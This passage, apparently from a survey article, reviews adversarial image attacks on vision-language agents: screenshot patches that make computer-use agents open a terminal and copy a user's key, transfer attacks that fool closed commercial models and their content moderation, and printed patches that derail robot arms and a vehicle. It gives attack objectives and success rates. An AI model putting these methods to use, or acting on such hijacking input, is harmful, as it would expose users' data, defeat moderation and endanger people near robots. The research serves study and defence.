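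The overall success rate of 20.3% depends heavily on the choice of models, so it is a poor guide to any particular agent. Attacks on Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 55.8% of the time and account for 67 of the 122 successes. Attacks on the other four models succeeded in 55 of 480 cases, or about 11%.

### Where the attacks failed

UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target text in every case, but the attack never changed the machine as intended. According to Liu and colleagues, the patch controlled this model well on a single screenshot but not over a series of steps. During live runs, the model often produced a single click or repeated an unrelated interface action instead of opening a terminal and entering a command. In 30 cases the parser accepted the harmful action, but the agent failed to complete it.

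The other models failed in different ways. Aguvis-7B often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the parser couldn't use. EvoCUA-8B tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting, and only 8 of its 60 accepted actions had the intended effect. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the harmless task. At the last stage, agents also typed into the wrong window, carried out steps in the wrong order or lacked the necessary permissions.

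The parser may not cause all of the loss between the text stage and the action stage. Liu and colleagues list the text results with the online runs, but elsewhere they describe that measure as offline, using saved screenshots. They also report failed cases in which the patch produced the target text offline but only a weak action on the live page. If the text results were measured offline, some models never wrote the command during the live run, so the parser had nothing to reject. Drawing the page in a browser, cropping it to the visible area and compressing the picture all alter the pattern slightly.

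The difference between Qwen3.5-4B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B is also partly due to the agent software. The Qwen models, which are general-purpose, ran inside a simple program that passed them the screenshot and instructions, while UI-TARS ran in its own published agent software. But Qwen3.5-9B ran inside the same program as Qwen3.5-4B and reached only 14.2% at the last stage, so the program can't explain the whole difference. The two Qwen models also don't show that larger models are safer, since there is only one of each size.

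Developers are trying to stop agents from clicking in the wrong place and losing track of tasks, and an agent without these faults would also carry out harmful commands more reliably. The 0% for UI-TARS is therefore not evidence of safety. By contrast, a parser that refuses terminal commands would still provide protection after the agent improved.

### A patch that works in one place

Liu and colleagues also tested the patch at different positions on the page. The model produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials when the patch was at the position used to compute it, but in 0 of 96 trials at eight surrounding positions. These figures cover only whether the model produced the target text, so moving the patch stopped the attack at its first stage. Random patches did not reliably produce the target text either, and harmless pictures of the same size never triggered the attack.

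This is probably because the vision encoder processes a picture in small squares. Moving a patch puts its pixels in different squares, which changes the numbers that the language model receives. Navot's advertisements may have survived moving because a detector such as YOLO applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, and because making it detect a button is easier than making a model produce an exact command.

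On a real website, a cookie banner, a different window size, a changed zoom level or a little scrolling can easily shift a patch. An attacker who computed the patch for a single position would therefore need to know the model and also be lucky enough for the patch to appear there.

But the weakness comes from how Liu and colleagues computed the patch, and an attacker can plan for movement. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for listings on shopping and booking sites in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. As in Wu and colleagues' tests, the label the agent has to give for the attacker's listing changes with the layout. At each step of the computation, Han, Li and colleagues varied the listing's position and its rivals, as Seip and Hein had done, but they also changed the target to the label the listing would have in that layout. The image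 therefore has to make the model write whichever label its listing has.

In the most demanding test, moving the listing while keeping the rival pictures the same reduced the success rate from 97% to 86% on average. When the rival pictures changed too, the rate was 80%. These results show that the 0 in 96 isn't a general limit on such attacks. However, these agents choose among a few similar slots of about the same size, so a picture might not work everywhere on a page.

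### A harmful step inside a normal task

Liu and colleagues describe one successful run in which a user asked for help installing tmux, a program for managing terminal windows. The agent visited a page that contained the patch. When it saw the patch, it opened a terminal with a keyboard shortcut and entered the attacker's command. The check on the machine confirmed that the target file had been copied to the attacker's folder. The agent then returned to installing tmux.

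Installing tmux is not one of the four harmless tasks listed for the 600 runs, so it may have been a separate demonstration. Liu and colleagues say that agents resumed the task in some of the successful cases, but they don't say how many.

A run like this may be worse for the user than one in which the agent breaks down, because the agent finishes the requested work and a test of task completion would record a success. The user would have to check the individual actions to find the copied key, so Liu and colleagues recommend keeping logs of screenshots and parsed actions.

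### Success rates based on text

A success rate measured on text shows that the attacker can control what the model writes. The attack requires this control, so a rate near zero would normally mean little risk to the user, but a high rate is much weaker evidence of harm. Among the five models in *AgentHijack*, the number of changed machines was 63% of the number of target texts for Qwen3.5-4B, 30% for Aguvis-7B, 20% for Qwen3.5-9B, 8% for EvoCUA-8B and 0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These percentages vary too much for a single conversion factor to estimate harm from the text rate. The text rate doesn't rank the models by harm either, since UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest text rate and the fewest changed machines.

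The studies measure text output differently. Liu and colleagues required only that the target text appear somewhere in the output, so the rest could still confuse the parser. Wang and colleagues required an exact and complete action, which a parser should accept. WebInject's rates of around 97% are therefore closer to the action stage in *AgentHijack* than to the text stage, but they still leave out what happens after a click or keystroke. The same limit applies to Aichberger and colleagues' programs. These can't go wrong between steps, as an agent can when it opens a terminal and then types, but they might still fail when they run.

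Counting only exact matches can also understate how well an attack works. *MissClick* (2026) deals with models that write the coordinates of a click as digits, which other software then converts into a position. Suppose the attacker wants a click at a horizontal position of 525. An exact-match test counts both 526 and 925 as failures, although 526 is only one pixel off and almost certainly hits the same button, while 925 is 400 pixels off. The targeted attack in *MissClick* gives more weight to the digits that move the click furthest.

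Han, Li and colleagues measured success by the click that the browser actually made. By that measure, the best of three earlier attacks averaged only 17.4% on the test tasks. One of the three was the attack that Wu and colleagues had used on shopping agents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Han, Li and colleagues had to adapt them to produce a click on one particular label, which they were not designed to do.

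Their own attack had an average success rate of 91.9%, partly because they analysed the agent's code to find out which parts of the model's output reach the browser. The parser discards any reasoning the model writes before its command. When the attack targeted the full output, which averaged 88 tokens, it succeeded 70.4% of the time. Targeting only the parts the parser keeps reduced the target to fewer than ten tokens and raised the success rate to 91.9%. An attacker who has the agent's code as well as the model may therefore be able to avoid some of the loss that Liu and colleagues measured at the parser.

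In a further test on 13 public websites, one type of agent reached the final outcome, such as a purchase or booking, in 86.9% of tasks. That was about 3 percentage points below the rate for the click alone. Pop-ups, login requirements and pages that didn't load caused most of the failures after the click.

The goals explain much of the contrast with the 20.3% in *AgentHijack*. A shopping agent already has to choose a listing, and after choosing the wrong one, it completes the purchase as part of its normal task. An agent that has to open a terminal and copy a key must leave its task and carry out several unfamiliar steps. Han, Li and colleagues also kept only tasks that the agent completed without an attack, used models that newer ones have replaced, and swapped the images in their own browser instead of uploading them to the sites.

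## Attacks that carry over to closed commercial models

In most successful attacks so far, the attacker had the parameters of the target model, or at least of the component that read the image. Many popular agents run on commercial models whose developers keep the parameters secret, so the attacker cannot compute the gradients used to craft a perturbation.

One way around this is to change the picture slightly, see how the reply changes, and repeat. This is hard with a chat model because it returns text rather than a score that rises gradually as the attacker gets closer. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran an older attack of this type, using about 800 queries per image. It succeeded at most 3% of the time on three commercial models.

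Attackers can instead develop perturbations on open models and transfer them to closed ones, which worked moderately well on Wu and colleagues' shopping agents. Newer methods work much better on commercial models, but only for some attack goals.

### Why most perturbations fit only one model

A perturbation can fit the model it was computed on too closely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on seven others with a budget of 16/255. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, made ResNet-50 misclassify 49% of the pictures and another network, VGG-16, 55%. Taking many small steps raised the rate on ResNet-50 to nearly 100% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 37%. The small steps also did worse than the single step on the other six networks,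 evidently because they exploited weaknesses peculiar to ResNet-50.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a perturbation to transfer to a vision-language model. The perturbation has to change the output of the target's vision encoder, even though the attacker computed it on a different encoder. That change then has to affect what the language model writes.

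Both conditions can fail because models rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took the 20% of image regions that mattered most to each model and measured the overlap between pairs of models, as the area in both selections divided by the area in either. For LLaVA-1.5 and a large CLIP encoder, the overlap was 0.11, although LLaVA-1.5 takes its encoder from CLIP. Two random selections would do equally well. They would share 4% of the picture and together cover 36%, which gives

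$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{0.2+0.2-0.2\times 0.2}=\frac{0.04}{0.36}\approx 0.11.$$

The regions that CLIP linked to a written description of the picture overlapped twice as much with the regions LLaVA relied on, at 0.22. This overlap is still low, but it suggests that an attacker should target what the picture shows, because models agree more on that than on which pixels matter.

### Pulling one picture towards another

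The newer attacks start with two pictures, a source and a target. The source is what a person will see, such as a butterfly. The target shows what the attacker wants the model to recognize instead, such as a man asleep among cats. The attacker changes the source, within the budget, until its CLIP vector points in nearly the same direction as the target's. Wu and colleagues had used short written descriptions as targets, which specify a scene in less detail than a picture does.

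Many models learn from captioned pictures and have to support similar descriptions, so a perturbation that moves a picture towards "cats on a bed" in one encoder may do the same in another. Attackers add two things to the basic method to make this more likely.

The first is random cropping, in which the program cuts random sections out of both pictures at every step, enlarges them and compares them. A pattern that works only when each pixel falls in a particular place stops helping as soon as the crop shifts. After hundreds of steps, the remaining changes suggest the target at many positions and sizes.

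The second approach, which Wu and colleagues use, is to attack several encoders at once. A change that exploits a weakness in one encoder raises only that encoder's score, while a change that resembles the target raises all of them.

M-Attack, a 2025 method by Li, Zhao and colleagues, combines crops with several encoders. The title of their paper claims success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

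Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, also change the target during the computation. They begin with a coarse, blocky version of the target and restore the detail in stages. They argue that starting with fine texture draws the computation towards patterns that only the surrogate models respond to. This fits with Wu and colleagues' better results from a shrunken copy of the picture.

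### O-Attack and the late layers

An encoder processes a picture in a series of layers, and the last one produces the vector that CLIP compares with captions. Earlier attacks of this type mostly tried to match only that vector. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this ties the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Their method, O-Attack, uses several of the late layers.

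Nie and colleagues chose these layers after comparing two CLIP models with two open vision-language models on 1,000 captioned photographs. For each layer, they looked at which photos it represents as similar, then compared these patterns of similarity between layers. For example, two layers agree if both place two beach photos close together and a kitchen far away. They didn't compare the layers' values directly because the encoders may use different numbers of dimensions and arrange them differently. Their measure is 1 when the two patterns match exactly.

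Pictures and captions corresponded across several late layers, and some earlier pairs of layers matched at least as well as the final pair. The best match between the largest CLIP model and the vision encoder of InternVL-3.5 was also not at the last layer. This is likely because the final layer completes the surrogate's own training task, while the layers just before it already represent the scene in a form that other models share. The early layers would not help because pictures and captions don't yet correspond there.

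A perturbation that has to satisfy several late layers can't rely on a peculiarity of the final step. O-Attack also checks that the encoders agree. For each encoder and each random crop, it computes a score r, the average similarity to the target over the chosen layers. Leaving out a second term that does the same with captions, it looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\big[\operatorname{mean}(r)-\lambda\,\operatorname{variance}(r)\big]$$

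within the budget, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose that one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on three encoders, and another scores 0.5 on all three. Both have a mean of 0.5. The first has a variance of 0.08, so with λ = 1 it gets 0.42 and the second gets 0.50. The attack prefers the second, which is the better bet for an encoder it has never seen. O-Attack also switches off random parts of the encoders at each step, which in effect gives it many slightly different surrogates.

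Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of layers does not itself prove that late layers help the attack. Their tests with parts of the method removed provide better evidence. Without the random switching, using the late layers of the image encoders raised the average success rate on six models from 60.7% to 71.2%. Adding the switching raised it to 81.4%. With a single CLIP model as the surrogate instead of three, the full method reached only 60.0%.

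O-Attack took about four minutes to compute one picture on a single consumer graphics card. Like M-Attack, it sends no queries to the target model during that time.

### What success means here

To score an attack, Nie and colleagues asked the target model to describe the altered picture and the target picture separately. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. The attack counted as successful if the rating was above 0.5.

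The judge is instructed to focus on the main subject, ignore fine details, and give a rating from 0.5 to 0.7 when the subject is the same but the perspective differs or details are missing. The attack success rate is therefore the share of pictures that the model mistakes for roughly the intended scene. It does not show that the attacker can choose the words of the description.

By this measure, O-Attack succeeded in an average of 77.1% of cases across ten models that Nie and colleagues call commercial. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two earlier methods that use the same three encoders, reached 36.2% and 44.0%. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, a later version of M-Attack with a fourth encoder, reached 65.5%.

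Nie and colleagues describe four of the ten models, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5, as open. But the attack did not use their parameters, and the average doesn't depend on them. It is about 81% on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok, whose parameters are secret. The attack's weakest result was 62.3% among the ten models, on MiMo V2.5, and 49.2% in a second group of 14, on Seed 2.0.

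The main tests used a budget of 16/255. Nie and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on six of the ten models.

| Budget | M-Attack | Best earlier method | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 69.7% | 81.4% |

Halving the perturbation budget lowers O-Attack's success rate by over 30 percentage points, whereas Bailey and colleagues, with full access to a model, made it output a fixed sentence just as reliably at 8/255 as at 16/255. An attacker who can't see the parameters has to make the image resemble the target to models in general, which takes larger changes. O-Attack's success rate at 8/255 also varies widely between models, from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5.

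In typical successes, the published descriptions include the target's main subjects but get some details wrong. When the source was a butterfly and the target a man in bed with cats, the models agreed on the man and the cats but disagreed on the number of cats. When the source was a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, most models reported sheep but put them in a truck, a trailer, a train or a speedboat. Some models also reported anomalies. Seed 2.0 described one altered picture as distorted and glitched, and Qwen 3.5 called the sheep surreal and digitally manipulated. An agent could in principle use such remarks as a warning sign, but the judge may still count the description as a successful attack.

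### Wrong answers and missed warnings

Asking a model to describe a picture is an easy test for this attack because the request is as broad as the attack's goal. Nie and colleagues also asked six models specific questions about the original pictures, using a standard visual question answering test. Average accuracy, on a measure that gives partial credit, fell from 60.7% on clean pictures to 16.1% under attack. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 21.9%.

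Any wrong answer lowers this accuracy, even one that doesn't match the attacker's target, so lowering it is easier than controlling what the model describes. M-Attack moved the descriptions to the target in only 39.7% of cases on the same six models, but it cut the accuracy to 29.3%, less than half the clean figure. Many pictures that count as failed attacks in the main test have therefore still lost information that an agent would need.

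The moderation results come closer to a real harm, because online platforms can use a vision-language model to screen uploads. Nie and colleagues gave two models pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection of unsafe images, and asked whether each picture contained a particular type of unsafe content. The table shows the share of unsafe pictures the models detected, averaged over four categories: illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content.

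| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

The models often supported the wrong verdict with a harmless description. For example, they described violent pictures as showing a decorated kitchen or people walking near a wall.

Moderation is unusually easy to attack because the attacker controls the whole picture, wants only a wrong judgement about what it shows, and can pick any harmless scene as the target. The attack still works if the model gets the details of that scene wrong. Even without an attack, the models missed a quarter to a third of the unsafe pictures, so a platform that relied on them alone would already have had a problem. The figures don't cover systems that combine such a model with other filters or human reviewers.

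### Longer reasoning

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning before answering did not consistently reduce the attack's success. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort.

They take that rise as a sign that reasoning can strengthen the attack. It may equally be chance, since six points is a small difference unless the test used several hundred pictures. It is easier to accept that reasoning doesn't protect the model, because this fits how these models work. The model reasons about the vision encoder's output, so if that output represents a market, more reasoning produces a more thorough description of a market.

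Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results are slightly more encouraging. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used extended thinking, their attack's success rate fell only from 64% to 60%, but the average similarity to the target description fell from 0.50 to 0.27. Most of the successes must therefore have been close to their threshold of 0.3. In many cases, the model seems to have recovered part of the original picture, but not enough for the attack to count as a failure.

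### A second test, with a different success rule

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy developed a transfer attack called VISTA and tested it on 100 pairs of pictures against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. VISTA addresses the problem that different models rely on different parts of a picture. They cover parts of the source picture with grey squares and have an open model, Qwen3-VL, describe the result. The attack concentrates the perturbation on the areas that change the description most when covered. It generates the perturbation using eight open encoders.

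This form of the attack never queries the target. It succeeded in 93% of cases on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini and 64% on Claude. A second version asks the target about the covered pictures, which raised the rates to 97%, 85% and 70%. It needs 121 queries per picture, which cost 15 to 21 US cents.

The extra guidance mattered mainly on Claude. M-Attack, which lacks it, reached 96% on GPT-5 and 81% on Gemini but only 9% on Claude. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the guidance from their own method, its success rate fell from 70% to 19% on Claude but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. A smaller perturbation budget also weakened the attack mainly on Claude. At 8/255, the second version still succeeded in 82% of cases on GPT-5 but in only 5% on Claude.

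These rates look higher than O-Attack's partly because the success rule is looser. Nie and colleagues required a similarity above 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted 0.3 as a success and also reported the second version's results under stricter rules.

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
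| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Human judgments support the looser rule. Three people judged 300 of the models' descriptions without knowing the automatic verdicts, and their majority verdict agreed with the 0.3 rule in 93.7% of cases. They, too, thought that most of these descriptions matched the target. The stricter rules measure how much of the target's detail the descriptions captured.

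Keyword matches follow the same pattern. Each target had three assigned keywords. In the version of the attack that never queried the model, the descriptions contained at least one keyword in 73% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but all three in only 10% to 19%. An attacker can therefore be fairly confident of getting a model to describe some animal, but not a particular animal of a particular colour in a particular place.

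Both groups tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their results disagree. M-Attack succeeded in 42.8% of Nie and colleagues' cases but in 9% of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's, even though the second figure comes from the looser rule. The two groups used different surrogates and samples, and perhaps different model settings. Nie and colleagues warn that a company can change its service between tests, so the same model name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Comparisons between attacks are a known weak point of this research. When Wang, Ge and colleagues tested methods for attacking classifiers under the same conditions, some failed to beat established ones. It is therefore safer to conclude that attacks often transfer to commercial models than to rely on any single percentage or on the ranking of the methods.

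Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of their altered pictures by hand to the web versions of the three models and report an overall success rate of 92%. So the attack doesn't depend on the programming interface, and it still works after any processing the websites apply to uploaded pictures. The rate is higher than the 79% average in the main test, and they may have chosen pictures that had already worked. If so, 92% overstates the success an attacker could expect with a new picture.

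### Where transfer fails

The failures to transfer are just as consistent. Neither Bailey and colleagues' images nor Aichberger and colleagues' wallpaper patch produced the attacker's chosen text on a model that wasn't used to compute them. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) reports unsuccessful attempts to find images that would make multiple models comply with requests they should refuse.

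These results are consistent with O-Attack if the meaning of a scene transfers but exact text does not. There is good reason to expect this, because thousands of different descriptions count as "sheep in a field", so an attack can move a model only part of the way and still produce one of them, while a particular command requires one exact string.

The surrogates also differ. A CLIP encoder is trained to represent what a picture shows, and the attacker targets that representation. The encoder has no language model to write replies, so a perturbation computed on CLIP encoders alone cannot be optimized to produce a reply in a fixed format. To do that, the attacker has to compute gradients through a complete vision-language model, and the result then depends on how that model turns pictures into words. Other models do this differently, even if they recognize the same scene.

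However, three results don't fit a simple division between meaning and exact text. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that would make a model comply with harmful requests, which it can do in many different words, so the images didn't have to produce an exact string. Seip and Hein's product photos only had to make the agent choose one listing out of five, yet they barely worked on two closed models. Han and colleagues' watermarks only had to make a model misread a page, yet they hardly transferred between Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5.

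A better distinction may be between what a picture shows and what the model does with it. Obeying a request, preferring a listing and writing a command are all things the model does, and an encoder couldn't represent any of them as a scene. The watermarks still don't fit this distinction well, since reading text is part of seeing. But Han and colleagues computed each watermark on one model, without the mixture of encoders that makes scenes transfer, so their result may reflect the method more than the goal.

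In this comparison, the successful attacks used several encoders and random crops, while most of the failed ones used one to three complete models. Nobody can tell from these experiments how much of the difference in success is due to the goal and how much to the method. The best evidence that the goal matters comes from the keyword results, where the success rate falls steeply as the attacker asks for more detail, even though the method, images and models stay the same.

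### From photographs to agents

These tests gave the model a single photograph, and the attacker could change all of it. In an agent's screenshot, the attacker's picture may fill only a small part of the image, a limitation that already weakened Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack. The newer attacks are stronger, but neither Nie and colleagues nor Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested them on a crowded page or in a complete agent. The 77% success rate on photographs therefore can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed against a shopping or desktop agent that runs on a closed model.

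The other large gap is that the success rates don't measure whether an attacker can change small print, such as a digit, on a page that a commercial model reads. Two invoices with totals of 1,250 and 7,250 are almost the same scene, so a judge that ignores fine details would give their descriptions a high rating.

One of Nie and colleagues' examples suggests that this would be hard. The source picture showed a motorboat with the brand name Yamaha on it. After the perturbation turned the scene into one with sheep, five of the 19 models whose descriptions they printed still mentioned Yamaha, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is only one picture, though, and the attack wasn't trying to remove the word.

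Agents are probably most exposed to current transfer attacks when they act on the general content of a picture that fills most of their input. The clearest example is a moderation system that removes or approves uploads. Another would be a shopping agent that opens a product photo at full size to check what it shows. Visible words, such as those in the *AdInject* advertisements, are still the easier way to make a closed model carry out a command.

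## Robots and vehicles misled through the camera

The attacks described so far misled agents that act through software. A robot's model controls motors, and an attacker may mislead it with a physical object placed in front of the camera. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", directly into movements.

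### From a picture to a movement

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms. At each step OpenVLA produces seven values: three for how far the gripper should move along each axis, three for its rotation, and one to open or close it. The model divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and picks a bin the way a language model picks its next token. Software then converts the bins back into numbers for the arm. Some newer models, such as Pi0 and RDT, generate a series of continuous movements instead.

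An ordinary attack on a classifier only has to make the model pick a wrong class. Here the wrong class may be the neighbouring bin, which differs by only about 0.007, too little to affect the task. Taowen Wang and colleagues therefore aimed for the value furthest from the correct one. If a movement can range from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, the target is −1. Their loss is

$$L=\sum_i\big(\bar{y}_i-y_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2,$$

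where the first term in the brackets is the average of the bins for movement i, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and the second is the target. The loss falls whenever probability shifts towards distant bins, even before one of them ranks first.

In simulation, four versions of OpenVLA failed an average of 23.5% of their tasks with no patch in view, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with the adversarial patch. An ordinary attack, which only pushed the model away from the correct bins, also made over 99% of tasks fail. The two attacks differed more in how far they moved the arm off course. When both targeted a single movement value, the ordinary attack caused about 14% of the largest possible error and the new one 21%. Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Taowen Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to rely on how the few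 robots in its training data looked.

### How one error leads to the next

The model controlling a robot chooses each movement from the current camera image. The movement changes the position of the arm, and the camera then photographs the new position. An error at one step therefore changes the image the model uses to choose the next movement.

Suppose a patch pushes the gripper b millimetres off course at every step, while the model corrects a share k of the error that has already built up. The error then develops as

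$$e_{t+1}=(1-k)\,e_t+b,$$

and settles at b/k. With a push of 2 mm and a correction of 10%, the gripper ends up 20 mm off, enough to miss a small object. If the model corrects nothing, the error reaches 100 mm after 50 steps. Real errors are less regular, but the example shows why a small, steady push can ruin a task and why a robot that corrects itself well may still finish.

The loop can also work against the attacker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *FreezeVLA* that a wrong movement often shifts the camera's view, so a perturbation computed for the old view quickly stops working. A patch fixed in the room stays part of the scene, but the arm can cover it or the camera can turn away from it.

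### A printed patch beside a robot arm

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), reports the robot experiment with the largest measured effect on real hardware. The attacker can query the model and use internal information, such as which parts of the image it attends to, but can't change the model, the instruction or the robot's controller. The attacker sees only the beginning of the task, 40 camera frames by default, and must then choose one patch to use for the rest.

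The attack first places the patch on the small region of the image that receives the most attention from the words of the instruction. It then computes a pattern meant to draw the model's attention for nouns such as "bottle" away from the objects they refer to, and to steer the arm in a direction that would bend its path sharply. The attack picks this direction from 100 random candidates. In simulation, leaving out either goal weakened the attack in most settings.

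For the physical test, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues printed an 18 × 18 cm patch and mounted it on a rigid support, roughly facing an overhead camera. A robot arm controlled by OpenVLA had to put a bottle into a pot or move a toy tiger from one bowl to another. It attempted each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. With the patch in view, the arm mishandled objects and usually failed.

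In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs less access, only the model's outputs. They printed a pattern on a sphere with a 3 cm radius and placed it in the workspace of a two-armed robot. At each step, the method adds small random changes to the sphere's texture, runs the robot in simulation, then subtracts the same changes and runs the robot again. The difference between the two runs shows which way to change the texture. The computation took about a week on one graphics card.

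| Real robot and task | Success without the object | Success with the object |
|---|---|---|
| One arm, bottle into pot (patch) | 72% | 12% |
| One arm, toy between bowls (patch) | 58% | 8% |
| Two arms running RDT, five tasks (sphere) | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Two arms running Pi0, five tasks (sphere) | 60.2% | 28.4% |

Yang and colleagues also report that 81.4% and 82.2% of the simulated effect remained on the real robot. These percentages are easy to mistake for the fall in the success rate.

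The drops in the table are too large to be chance, but they were measured against scenes with no added object, so they don't separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of adding any unusual object. In simulations by Liu, Lin and colleagues (*One Patch, Many Policies*, 2026), a random patch with sides of 25 cm cut the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 95.5% to about 62%, but that of another, LaWAM, only from 99% to about 92%. A patch computed on FastWAM cut the rates to 32.5% and about 37%, respectively. A harmless print might therefore account for part of the 60-point drop for the bottle, but probably not most of it.

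Earlier, Taowen Wang and colleagues tested their patch on a physical robot arm in 100 trials and reported an attack success rate of just over 43%, compared with up to 100% in simulation.

### Why a printed patch is usually visible

A file reaches a model with its pixel values largely intact, but a printed patch doesn't. The printer changes the colours, the lamp or the sun changes the brightness, and the patch looks smaller from a distance and distorted from the side. An attacker can prepare for this by optimising over many such variations, a technique called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the patch p that solves

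$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L\big(f(T(x,p),\,q),\,y^{*}\big)\big],$$

where T places the patch in the scene x with a random angle, size and brightness, and the other symbols are those of the first section. In practice, the program draws a few random variations at every step and follows the average gradient. A change that helps from one angle and hurts from another cancels out, so the patch keeps only what works under most conditions.

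Yang and colleagues rotated the texture by any angle, varied its size and contrast by up to 20%, and shifted its brightness by up to 10% of the range. Liu and colleagues modelled the geometry more closely. Their program calculates where the corners of the patch fall in each of the robot's two camera images and stretches the pattern to fit. It then compares distances at each pixel so that objects in front of the patch hide the part behind them.

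Fine patterns rarely survive these variations. Suppose a patch is 42 pixels wide in the camera image, and four neighbouring pixels differ from their surroundings by +8, −8, +8 and −8 brightness levels. At twice the distance, the patch is 21 pixels wide, and those four pixels blend into one that differs by zero. A coarse pattern of large, strongly coloured areas would still be visible. In simulation, blurring or compressing the camera image lowered the average success rate of Xiaofei Wang and colleagues' patch only from 81% to about 80%.

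The patch also covers only a small part of the view, so it needs strong contrast to have much effect. Even with less contrast, a printed pattern would be a visible object added to the scene. Physical attacks are therefore seldom imperceptible, and the attacker can at best make the object look ordinary. Jiahui Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this with an image generator in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They start from a normal picture and have the generator redraw it in small steps, each adjusted to mislead the robot, so the result still looks like a picture someone might have left on the table.

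### A vehicle with altered camera images

The main driving experiment used a real vehicle and altered its camera images digitally, without a physical patch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, had full access to the models they attacked and changed the images before the model received them. The perturbation covered the whole image, with a budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. It might be visible to someone looking at the frames, but not to anyone in traffic.

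A driving model's view keeps changing, and passengers can word the same command in several ways. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write variants of each command. They also simulated changes of perspective and picked the frames in which the driving model attended to the most different parts of the scene. They then computed a perturbation intended to work across all these commands and frames.

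The first test of the attack was in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a model called LMDrive. Averaged over five runs, the score for collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.83 to 2.95, and the score for leaving the road rose from 1.44 to 5.19. These averages are somewhat noisy, since one of the weaker attacks appeared to reduce collisions with vehicles.

In daylight tests on the real vehicle, a model called Dolphins received the command "go straight". The vehicle left its route in 7 of 10 runs with the perturbation and in none of 10 without it. If the perturbation had no effect, all seven deviations would fall in the attacked runs only about once in 650 times. Ten attacked runs give only a rough estimate of the deviation rate, which could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The vehicle warned and braked within half a second in only two of the seven deviations.

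The experiment shows that a misled model can steer a real vehicle off its route, but not that an outsider could cause this from the roadside, because the attacker would have to get between the camera and the model. Someone with that much access to a vehicle may have simpler ways to interfere with it. The attack was also weaker without access to the target model. On a test of driving questions, it lowered one model's score by 17 points when the perturbation was computed on that model and by 7.5 points when it was computed on another. A related group improved this transfer between models in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), using a second model to work out which misreadings would be dangerous in the current traffic.

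Newer work studies patches that an attacker could print. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes tests in the CARLA simulator with patches computed without access to the model's parameters. The patch is meant to hide a pedestrian at a crossing in one scenario and to change the steering on a motorway in the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether patches made for one driving model also work on others.

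### Stopped, wrong and attacker-chosen movements

Wrong movements are the best-documented failure, since the real arms and vehicle all made them. The evidence that attacks can stop a robot comes mainly from simulation benchmarks. *FreezeVLA* describes an attack that makes a model produce the token for "do nothing" or for the end of a movement. The attacker has the model's parameters and changes each pixel value of the camera image by at most 4/255.

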